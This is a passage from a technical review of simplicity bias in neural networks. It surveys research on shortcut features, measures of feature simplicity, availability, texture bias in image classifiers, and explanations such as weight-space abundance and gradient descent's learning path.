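But training lowers the loss on the training set, where the difference was much smaller. Five of the six networks labelled at least 99.5% of their training examples correctly. The linear feature alone allows only 95%, so these networks must have memorised most of the exceptions. Puli and colleagues found the same combination of a shortcut and memorised exceptions in their linear network. This combination fits the training data nearly as well as a slab would, and its disadvantage appears only on new data. For these five networks, one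 could still say that simplicity determined which of two nearly equal ways of fitting the training set they learned.

The smallest network is harder to explain this way. It lacked the capacity to memorise all the exceptions and finished with 98.4% accuracy on the training data, although a network of the same size can reach about 100% by using the slabs. The bias is at least strong enough to outweigh a difference in predictivity between features, and it can also reduce accuracy on the training data.

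### How more data changes the result

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a complex feature should win. They compare learning to compressing the training labels into as few bits as possible. The total cost is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, plus the bits needed to correct its errors on N examples. The second part grows with N, so a complicated but more accurate rule becomes the cheaper one when

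N > (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits saved per example)

A feature that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, and a perfect feature leaves none. If the rule based on the perfect feature took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would need about 3,500 examples before it gave a shorter total description of the rule and the labels. When the features are equally predictive, the simpler rule gives the shorter description however much data there is. In tests on pictures of coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features as the amount of data increased, in the order the theory predicts.

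Paren found a similar dependence on the amount of data with parity features. A parity feature is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn. In one experiment, networks could use either an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time or another feature whose length and reliability varied. With 80,000 or more examples, both a plain feedforward network and a Transformer (the design behind most chatbots) learned to use the better feature in every case.

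The outcome was different when five short features, each right 60% of the time, competed with a single perfect one. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost completely but usually failed to use the perfect feature when it was 10 bits or longer. An unlimited supply of new examples improved the feedforward network's accuracy, while the Transformer often did worse. So the preference for a simple, less reliable feature depends on the amount of data, the size of the difference in reliability, and the network.

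### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied equally predictive features that people can see. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, then made training sets in which two of these properties always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. The third property varied independently of the label.

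After training, they froze the network and measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover the object's colour or shape from the activity of one of its upper layers. A feature that can be recovered this way is *decodable*, which doesn't mean that the network relies on it. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. When shape and texture predicted it equally well, shape was more decodable. The order was the same in both architectures they tested. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature even harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, although that feature predicted the label perfectly.

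Before training, when the weights were still random, colour was already the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The trained networks favoured the features in the same order. This gives a way to predict which feature a network will use before training it. The evidence is thin, though, because three features can be ranked in only six ways, so the orders could have matched by chance. It also doesn't show that networks use a feature because it is easy to decode, since something else about colour might explain both.

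Hermann and Lampinen also ran an experiment that measured which feature a network relied on. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. One half contained an easy feature that a linear rule could extract, and the other contained a hard feature that required combining bits non-linearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the reliability of the easy one varied. When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network used the hard one. By the time the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on it, even though the hard feature was still more reliable. The easy feature was again easier to decode before training. The network had only 256 training examples, so a larger set might have changed the point at which it switched.

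### The texture-bias finding

All of these experiments used data built to contain particular features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of networks trained on ordinary photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CNNs are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. The researchers made the conflicting-cue pictures mentioned in the previous section, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using software that repaints one picture in the style of another.

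ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled that picture "Indian elephant". Across 1,280 such pictures, when people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the training pictures contribute to the preference for texture. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same architecture, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot recognise overall shapes. On ordinary ImageNet, the right label was among its top five guesses 70% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. For a network with the same restriction trained and tested on the repainted pictures,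 the figure was 10%. Small details are therefore highly predictive in ImageNet, though less so than the whole picture. A preference for them could reflect the statistics of the photographs as well as a bias towards simple features.

### Challenges to texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainted pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture an advantage. They also note that parts of the texture source's shape often remain visible. The human participants answered by clicking icons showing object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

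In their own method, they remove or weaken one kind of information at a time and measure how much accuracy is left. They cut a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffle the pieces to destroy large-scale shape, and use a 6-by-6 grid to destroy smaller shapes as well. A smoothing filter removes about half of the texture, by their measurements, while keeping most of the edges, and converting the picture to greyscale removes the colour. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

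| | Large-scale shape removed | Small-scale shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when small-scale shape was removed than when texture was reduced. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy the network retained, without any change to the architecture. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture.

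The two studies contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. Pictures in which shape and texture conflict test which one determines a network's answer when both are present, while reducing the texture tests how well the network manages with less of it. A network that normally follows texture might still do well on the second test by using what remains or by relying on shape. The studies also use the word "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues would class the outline of a single bottle as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that depends heavily on small parts of a picture and less on how they are arranged. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that their filters never remove a feature completely, and that shuffling adds artificial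 edges that could lower accuracy.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that the measured preference between shape and texture depends heavily on the test pictures. People often disagreed about which texture the repainted pictures showed. The researchers made a cleaner set in which each picture shows only a shape or only a texture, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct label. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the repainted pictures and 0.49 on the cleaner ones. But the cleaner pictures never show both cues together, so they measure how well a network recognises each cue separately and cannot show which of two equally predictive cues it would follow in a conflict.

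### From built data to photographs

The slab and digit experiments show that a network can completely ignore a predictive feature. But in the studies of ImageNet networks, even the basic ResNet-50 used several kinds of information at once, since it lost some accuracy whichever kind the researchers suppressed. This would be expected if no single simple feature is enough to label ImageNet. Colour was the strongest cue in the artificial pictures, but networks lost almost all their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues left only colour in photographs.

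The order of preference among features also does not carry over reliably from one data set to another. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with artificial pictures, networks favoured shape over texture, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite in networks trained on ImageNet. The two studies used different measurements and different kinds of pictures. A plain triangle in a generated image may be much easier to detect than the shape of a dog in a photograph, which changes with its pose and the camera angle. How simple shape is as a feature therefore depends on the data set.

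The closest match to the slab result in photographs comes from Morwani and colleagues, who can run their test without naming the features. They look for a small number of directions in the input that alone determine a network's output. If they combine the part of one picture that lies along those directions with the rest of another picture, the output should match that for the first picture. A second network must also be able to do well using only what the first one ignored. They report this pattern on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and on a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds. The networks had only one hidden layer, and the directions they used may not correspond to recognisable features such as a background or a colour.

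A bias towards simplicity can also help networks classify photographs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes a penalty that pushes networks towards simpler functions during training. The penalty raised the average accuracy of a version of CLIP adapted to ImageNet from 53.7% to 55.3% on five shifted test sets. According to the paper, the method may fail when a simpler feature is easier to exploit but less useful under changed conditions.

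## What makes a feature simple for a learner

Shah and colleagues knew which of their features was simplest because they had built each one from thresholds on a single number and could count the thresholds. Researchers can't do this with ordinary data such as photographs, so they need another way to identify the simplest feature before they can test whether networks rely on it. They have proposed several measures, which sometimes lead to different answers.

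### Rival measures

One way to measure a feature's simplicity, used by Shah and colleagues, is to count the straight pieces in a decision boundary. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* notes that counts of a network's linear regions depend on its architecture and are hard to estimate for large networks. It proposes fitting a polynomial to the trained network and using the polynomial's effective degree instead. Degree ranks slab features in the same order as counting pieces does. A polynomial of degree 1 can separate the classes for a linear feature, but a 5-slab needs degree 4 because the polynomial must cross zero four times.

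Description length is a more general measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest computer program that carries it out. For example, a short loop can print a thousand alternating zeros and ones, but a program that prints the results of a thousand coin flips would almost certainly have to contain nearly the whole list. The rule "Answer cow if the lower half of the picture is green" would need only a short program, while a rule for recognising a cow's shape from any angle would need a long one. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers have to estimate it.

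Another measure of simplicity is frequency. A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as its input changes, so sin(x) has a lower frequency than sin(50x). A 7-slab feature, where the class changes six times along the range, needs higher frequencies than a single threshold. Pictures also have spatial frequencies. A clear sky contains mostly low ones, and a zebra's stripes add higher ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure because earlier measures of simplicity bias relied on carefully controlled data sets.

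For rules that act on strings of bits, a common measure is sensitivity. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, define it as

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped))

A rule's sensitivity is the average number of bits in a random string that would change the answer if flipped on their own. A rule that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1. In a majority vote among three bits, flipping a bit changes the answer only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so the sensitivity is 1.5. A parity rule over three bits has a sensitivity of 3, because every flip changes the answer.

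Availability, a term Hermann and colleagues introduced, depends on both the feature and the learner. Suppose each picture contains a large circle and a small square, and each shape's colour predicts the label. The two rules are equally short and smooth, but a network may still learn to use the circle's colour more easily.

### Where the measures disagree

A parity rule on 20 bits takes only a line or two of code, but its sensitivity is 20, the highest possible. A table that lists an answer, chosen by coin flip, for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings takes about a million bits to describe, but its sensitivity is only about 10, because flipping a bit changes the answer half the time. The parity rule is therefore far simpler than the random table by description length, but more complex by sensitivity.

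Networks do not follow either measure consistently. Paren trained a feedforward network and a Transformer on 8,000 examples of a 16-bit parity feature, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, and both then labelled new strings correctly. As description length would predict, they had learned the short rule rather than just memorised the examples. But the feedforward network needed ten times as much data to learn a 22-bit feature reliably. Specifying which half of the input bits count takes about 14 bits of description for the 16-bit feature and 19 for the 22-bit one, so the feature became much harder to learn although its description grew by only about five bits.

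Sensitivity better predicts which rule a network learns in an experiment by Peters and colleagues. They trained Transformers on bit strings with some bits flipped at random, but kept the labels from the original strings. Under this noise, a different rule can get about as many of the noisy examples right as the rule that produced the labels. When the original rule was a random function of a few bits, Transformers typically reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but failed on clean ones, especially when the best rule for the noisy strings had lower sensitivity than the original.

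Low frequency does not reliably predict what a network learns first from images either. For *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues made four sets of artificial images, each with four classes. In every set, one class contained frequencies from a single band, which ranged from the lowest in one set to the highest in another. A ResNet-18 network learned to recognise that class first in all four sets. On photographs, it was quick to learn zebras, which have unusually strong middle and high frequencies. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks first learn whichever frequencies best distinguish a class. Their experiment measures which class a network learns first, so it does not directly show which of two equally predictive features the network would use.

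Paren argues that all these measures reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, and that they are likely to agree closely outside specially constructed cases. That may be true of the cow photographs, where every measure would probably rank the ground as simpler than the animal. The argument is less helpful for pairs such as shape and texture.

### Whether the explanation is circular

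"Simple" must be defined independently of what the network ends up using. Otherwise, "networks use the simplest feature" is true by definition and explains nothing. Availability comes close to this problem. Hermann and colleagues use the term for factors that make a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity alone would justify, so networks necessarily favour available features. Experiments can test whether a particular property, such as an object's size, makes a feature more available.

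The explanation is not circular if researchers measure the simplicity of the tied features before training a network on them, then check whether the measurement predicts which one the network uses. Many of the measures can be used this way.

| Measure | How to obtain it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the boundary, or sensitivity | Calculate it from the definition of the feature | Before any training |
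| Size of an object, or scale of a feature | Measure it in the data | Before any training |
| Decodability | Fit a linear classifier to the activity of the starting network | Before training on the tied features |
| Smallest network that can learn the feature | Train other networks on that feature alone | Without the tied features |
| Description length estimated from learning | Train other networks on that feature alone | Without the tied features |
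| Degree of a polynomial fitted to the trained network | Analyse the trained network | Only afterwards |

Hermann and Lampinen's finding that colour was the easiest feature to decode before training is one such prediction. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) made similar predictions for language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They measured how easily they could decode a feature from a model that had learned from large amounts of text but had not yet been trained further on a particular task. This measurement, together with how much evidence the new training data gave against the shortcut, predicted when the model would rely on the shortcut.

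These predictions could have turned out wrong, so they are not true by definition.

### Varying availability and predictivity separately

Hermann and colleagues built data in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts with two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ makes the number's sign match the label more often. When μ is 1.28, the sign matches 90% of the time, so the predictivity is 0.9.

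They then turn the two numbers into an input with 100 dimensions:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications of the two features. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how well it predicts the label. The researchers could also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing it through one or more random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input.

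Both features carry some information about the label, so even the best possible classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. To allow for this, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 points that paired 30 values of one feature with 30 values of the other. They scored how much more closely the network's answers followed the sign of the shortcut than the sign of the core feature. They then calculated the same score for a statistically optimal classifier and subtracted it:

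shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

This quantity is zero if a network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the evidence justifies. It differs from the shortcut bias that Li and colleagues calculate from pairs of photographs.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, such as when its predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. In that setting, deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. In a separate test with equal amplification, networks favoured a feature with little nesting over a more deeply nested one.

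To see whether the same thing happens in pictures, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut set the colour of the circle, and the core feature set the colour of the square. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 network became more biased towards the circle as the circle was enlarged, up to five times the square's area. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive. In many photographs the background covers more of the picture than the animal does, so size may be one reason networks use grass to identify cows.

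They also trained networks to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, covered parts of the background, or removed the background's colour. Blurring the background, which removes only high spatial frequencies, had the same effect, so the background's availability did not come from its low frequencies alone.

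### Why linear networks can lack the bias

Hermann and colleagues also explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks mathematically. When a very wide network takes a training step on one example, its output on another changes by an amount that depends on the neural tangent kernel, a function of the two inputs that stays nearly fixed during training. Their analysis covers two-layer networks and assumes that the examples in each class lie close together.

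The kernel of a linear network is the dot product of the two inputs, so for tightly grouped data, the network's prediction depends only on how far the input lies along the line joining the centres of the two classes. If the scale of one feature in the training data changes slightly, the whole prediction grows or shrinks but keeps its shape. After correcting for overall size, the prediction is equally insensitive to the scale of either feature, whatever their amplifications.

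With ReLU units, two patterns contribute, and changing the scale of a feature changes the proportions in which they combine. The prediction is then more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a is a feature's amplification, and μ determines its predictivity. Two equally predictive features have the same μ, so any difference in amplification biases the network towards the more available one. For features with predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the result predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

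A linear network can lack an availability bias when two features sometimes disagree and still have one when they never do. Hermann and colleagues' experiments included examples in which the features disagreed, so a single combination of weights gave the lowest squared error. Under that condition, doubling the size of a feature halves its best weight and leaves its contribution unchanged. In the photographs used to train the linear cow and camel network, shape and ground never disagreed. The steeper slope along the ground weight therefore determined where training stopped, and vivid ground contributed four times as much to the output as shape.

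Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the assumption that examples of a class lie close together. They study data that fall into clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and assume that the clusters containing the shortcut hold most of the examples. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, a linear network trained on the squared gap gives the direction of each cluster a weight of size

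w = πm / (s + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and s is the average variance within clusters. If s is zero and m is 1, every cluster gets a weight of 1 regardless of its size. If m stays at 1 but s is 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of about 0.64, and one with 10% gets about 0.17. The network then relies more on whatever distinguishes the larger cluster.

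The two results are compatible, because the weights that Lim and colleagues derive are optimal for a linear network on those data. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond the optimum, so they would not call this reliance a bias. It could still make the network fail when cows start appearing on sand.

Lim and colleagues also propose estimating availability in real photographs by calculating how closely a set of labels matches the patterns that the network's kernel learns fastest. In photographs of birds and faces, labels based on a shortcut had higher availability than the correct labels. But the researchers identified the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. In a more controlled test, they added a patch to the corner of pictures of digits, and its availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels.

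### Counting the cost in bits

Marty and colleagues' compression account weighs the length of a rule against the cost of its errors. For a rule p, the formula is

total cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the length of the rule in bits, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label with this rule instead of the true probabilities.

Suppose a shortcut rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs an extra 0.05 bits to encode each label, which is roughly what a rule that is wrong once in 180 examples would need. The core rule takes 600 bits to describe and needs no extra bits per label.

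| Training examples | Cost of the shortcut rule | Cost of the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 bits | 600 bits |
| 10,000 | 600 bits | 600 bits |
| 50,000 | 2,600 bits | 600 bits |

The shortcut has the shorter total description up to 10,000 examples, after which the core rule does. In an exact tie, both rules need the same number of extra bits, so the shortcut's description stays 500 bits shorter however many photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand the training set contains. Photographs of cows on sand or camels on grass would add bits to the shortcut's description and could make the core rule's description the shorter one.

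Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training networks on one feature at a time, with the other features shuffled so that they carry no information. A network predicts each new label from the examples before it, and the less probability it gives the correct label, the more bits that label takes to encode. The estimated length of the rule is the total number of extra bits needed before the predictions stop improving. For instance, if a network guessed the first 100 labels blindly and predicted the rest perfectly, each of those 100 would take 1 bit, so the length would be 100 bits. A rule is therefore simple in this sense if the network can learn it from few examples.

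In tests on coloured digits, the task was to classify each digit as below 5 or not. In one experiment, the digit always predicted the right answer and the colour did so 75% of the time. Networks switched from using colour to using the digit as the amount of data grew.

In another experiment, the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time, and the link between colour and label was reversed in half of the pictures. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which half a picture belonged to, so pattern and colour together gave the label exactly. A network had to memorise 100 patterns to use this combination. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on the digit, which was the core feature, but with more data they switched to pattern and colour.

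Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. This strongly supports the theory within a narrow setting, since all the networks were small and feedforward and the pictures were simple. The networks also switched gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

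Estimating description length in this way also makes it more similar to availability. Multiplying a feature by 64 hardly changes the length of a computer program that uses it, but may let a network learn the feature from fewer examples, which would lower the feature's estimated description length for that network.

### Parity features and Transformers

Paren's study tests how well such measures apply to Transformers. It treats a parity feature as less available the more bits it has. Compared with a feedforward network, the Transformer was relatively less affected by noise in the labels and more affected by the length of the feature. This suggests that the feedforward network might favor a longer rule for a small gain in reliability when the Transformer would not. However, Paren did not match the networks closely. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning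 rate.

The compression account is also incomplete for the Transformer, because it includes the number of examples but not the number of training steps. When Paren limited training to 10,000 steps, 8,000 examples gave better results than fewer or more. On an 18-bit feature, a Transformer with 2,400 examples labelled 99% of its training set correctly but only 54% of new examples. With 80,000 examples, it scored 51% even on the training set, which is close to guessing. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the data raised accuracy with 80,000 examples to 100% on both training and new examples.

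Training for more steps did not completely remove the problem. On a 22-bit feature, accuracy on the training set was 90% with 24,000 examples and 77% with 240,000, although the network trained for ten times as many steps on the larger set. Accuracy on new examples still improved, from 60% to 70%. So a network may not find a longer rule in the time available, even when that rule gives the shortest total description of the data.

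### How pretraining changes what is simple

The same feature can also be simple for one network and complex for another because of what each has already learned. A language model first trains on general text (pretraining) and later on a particular task (fine-tuning), so fine-tuning starts from learned weights rather than random ones.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reported that the language model RoBERTa only eventually came to prefer rules based on linguistic features. Lovering and colleagues' finding suggests this is because pretraining can make a feature easier to decode, and models are more likely to rely on features they can already extract easily.

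Later work shows that the effect of pretraining varies between models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. One of its tests uses examples that fit both a linguistic feature, such as the form of the main verb, and a surface feature, such as the relative position of words. Most models favoured the surface feature. More pretraining data generally strengthened the preference for linguistic features, but this also depended on the pair of features and the architecture. One small model, ELC-BERT, sometimes favoured linguistic features much more strongly than Llama 2, which was trained on far more text.

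*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) extends this kind of test to a second language. A model could learn that a verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. "The dogs play" fits both rules, but "The dogs near the donkey play" fits only the first, because "donkey" is closer to the verb than "dogs". The researchers vary how many sentences in the first language distinguish the rules, then train the model on a second language that contains no such sentences. Finally, they test whether the evidence from the first language affects which rule the model applies in the second.

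Earlier training can use a formal language instead of a natural one. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) trains a model on a language of matching brackets for 2,000 steps before the main training, to give it a weak bias towards hierarchical structure without teaching it any rules of grammar.

Under the compression account, pretraining could change which of two equally predictive features a network uses. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains some of the information needed to describe a complex rule, so describing the rule takes fewer additional bits. If pretraining reduced the description of the core rule in the earlier example from 600 bits to 80, it would be shorter than the 100-bit shortcut. The network would then be expected to use shape, even though the photographs of cows and camels were the same and both features were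 still equally predictive.

### Comparison with people

People also favour some features over others that predict a category equally well. If someone sees several yellow spheres, each called a "fep", the word could refer to their colour or their shape. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) note in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* that people, from a very young age, generally extend such a word to objects of the same shape. The networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained from random weights relied on colour instead.

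Networks use some features that people could easily overlook, even if those features predict the label well. Hermann and colleagues, for example, mention networks that classify pictures by individual pixels instead of the objects in them.

Allen and colleagues tested three vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, on problems like the one with the yellow spheres. The models generally favoured shape over colour, as people do, and in most cases this preference was stronger when they received pictures instead of descriptions. They gave more weight to colour when a description mentioned it before shape.

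The vision-language models had learned from large collections of pictures and text, whereas Scimeca and colleagues' networks began with random weights, so previous training may account for some of the difference. The tests also differed, because the vision-language models saw the examples as part of a prompt and answered without any change to their weights. Their answers show which feature they favour after training, but not which one gradient descent would favour if the same objects were the training data.

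## Why training settles on the simple feature

The loss contains no term for simplicity, so when two features predict the label equally well, something else must lead networks to the simpler one. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. According to the *abundance* explanation, far more combinations of weights compute simple functions than complex ones, so almost any search for a good fit will end at a simple function. According to the *path* explanation, gradient descent learns simple features sooner, which removes the error that would have driven the network to learn the others. The *settings* explanation attributes the preference to design choices, such as the rule for updating the weights or the activation function σ.

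If training finds simple functions because more parameter settings produce them, a search without gradients should also find them. If the path that training takes through those settings matters, changing the update rule should change the result even when the network and data stay the same. If the preference depends on the activation function σ, replacing σ should weaken or reverse it.

### How common simple functions are

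Suppose we set every weight in a network at random and do no training. The network then computes some function, and repeating this many times shows how often each function appears. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, use an approximate upper limit on the probability P(f) of getting a function f:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the function's approximate description length in bits, estimated by compressing a list of its outputs. The constants a and b do not depend on the function. Limits of the same form apply to many other systems that turn inputs into outputs, including some in biology.

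Suppose a is 1, b is 0, the rule "label by the ground" takes 20 bits to describe, and the rule "label by the animal's shape" takes 30. At most about one random network in a million would compute the ground rule, and at most about one in a billion would compute the shape rule. If both rules are as common as the limit allows, the ground rule is 1,024 times as common. This ratio stays the same after we discard every random network that mislabels a training photograph, because both rules fit all the photographs.

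The formula gives only an upper limit, so it shows that complex functions must be rare but not that every simple function is common. The ratio between the two rules also depends on a, and would be only 32 to 1 if a were 0.5.

A value of *a* slightly below 1 has a large effect because the number of functions with a description length of *K* bits grows roughly as 2^*K*. When *a* is 1, each function's probability falls fast enough to cancel this growth, and random networks are about equally likely to have any level of complexity. When *a* is 0.8, 100-bit functions are together about 65,000 times as common as 20-bit functions, although each one is much rarer.

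Mingard and colleagues tested this on functions that give a yes-or-no answer to every string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings and about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network with the S-shaped activation function tanh, and adjusted the bias towards simplicity by changing the spread of the weights. With a spread of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most draws produced one.

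They then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, so many more solutions are possible than in a tie between two features. When the correct function was simple, networks that started with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors on new strings than those that started with a spread of 8. The function that the networks with a spread of 1 learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one, while the networks with a spread of 8 typically learned functions that were too complex.

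This comparison does not fully separate the effect of abundance from that of the path, because changing the spread also changes where gradient descent starts. A further test strengthens the case for abundance. Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the learned functions would be from two quantities: how often random networks have each level of complexity, and how well the best functions at that level fit the data. Neither quantity involves gradient descent, yet the predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks for both spreads.

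Changing the spread of the starting weights hardly affected the simplicity bias in networks with ReLU neurons. Shah and colleagues likewise found that networks relied on the linear feature whether their starting weights were a tenth or ten times the usual size.

Mingard and colleagues explain only why large networks do well on new data at all, and they expect gradient descent to add biases of its own. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) reports that training wide networks gives roughly the same results as random sampling, but that this stops being true when networks begin to learn new internal features. Mingard also studied a simplified network in which the smallest weights able to compute a function correspond to the shortest logical formula for it. In that network, a penalty on large weights strengthened the bias towards simplicity, so the abundance of weight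 settings that produce simple functions was not the only source of the bias.

### Searching without gradients

A more direct test is to remove gradient descent. A method called Guess and Check draws random weights until some fit the training data. Such weights are rare, so the method is practical only for small problems. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of experiments with conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check did about as well on new data as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that work, and in their own experiments Guess and Check did worse, especially in wide networks.

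*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of random search to the architecture. Standard networks with random weights compute simple functions, so those that fit the training data usually do well on new data. Chiang and colleagues' results held with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to lack this bias toward simplicity. Standard networks also have low-loss solutions that generalize poorly, but random sampling is unlikely to find them.

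Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a general version of this result. They consider a large ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a small network of width w and depth d could also explain the data, then with high probability the large network's error rate on new examples is at most of the order of

wdWD / n

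ignoring logarithmic factors. The result holds even though the random draw takes no account of simplicity.

A large network can contain a small one in a vast number of ways. Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons and the small network uses only ten of them. A layer has a million weights, but only the 10,000 leading into those ten neurons must be close to particular values. The other 990,000 can vary freely because they lead to neurons the small network doesn't use. A function that needs all 1,000 neurons constrains many more weights, so a far smaller share of the possible settings produces it.

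Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels. If m labels are wrong and m is small enough compared with n, random weights that fit every label, including the wrong ones, still mostly follow the underlying rule. The same reasoning could apply to a near-tie, with the few cows on sand treated as wrong labels. A random network that fitted all the photographs could then follow the ground rule almost everywhere and memorise the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' trained networks did.

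However, abundance does not always favour the simple solution. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorization, in which a network must reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements of it. Many tables fit the measurements. The correct one is simple in that it has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of just a few. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent from small starting weights does well on this problem.

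Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a class of functions σ that includes tanh, Guess and Check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the measurements. They also proved that for networks without a nonlinear σ, Guess and Check improves with depth and approaches perfect reconstruction. In the wide networks, gradient descent finds a simple solution that random sampling would miss, so the abundance of simple solutions cannot explain its success.

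This is consistent with Madhow and Wang's theorem. Its upper bound on the error rate grows in proportion to W, so with a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. The two results also concern different functions σ.

Most of these studies test networks on new data of the same kind as the training data, which would not show which of two equally predictive features a network uses. Madhow and Wang's theorem would hold whether the random network used the ground or the shape, as long as a small network could compute the rule. Mingard and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because they measured the complexity of the functions the networks learned.

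### Gradient starvation

The path explanation starts from the shape of the log-loss. For an example with output margin q, the slope of each weight contains the factor

1 / (1 + e^q)

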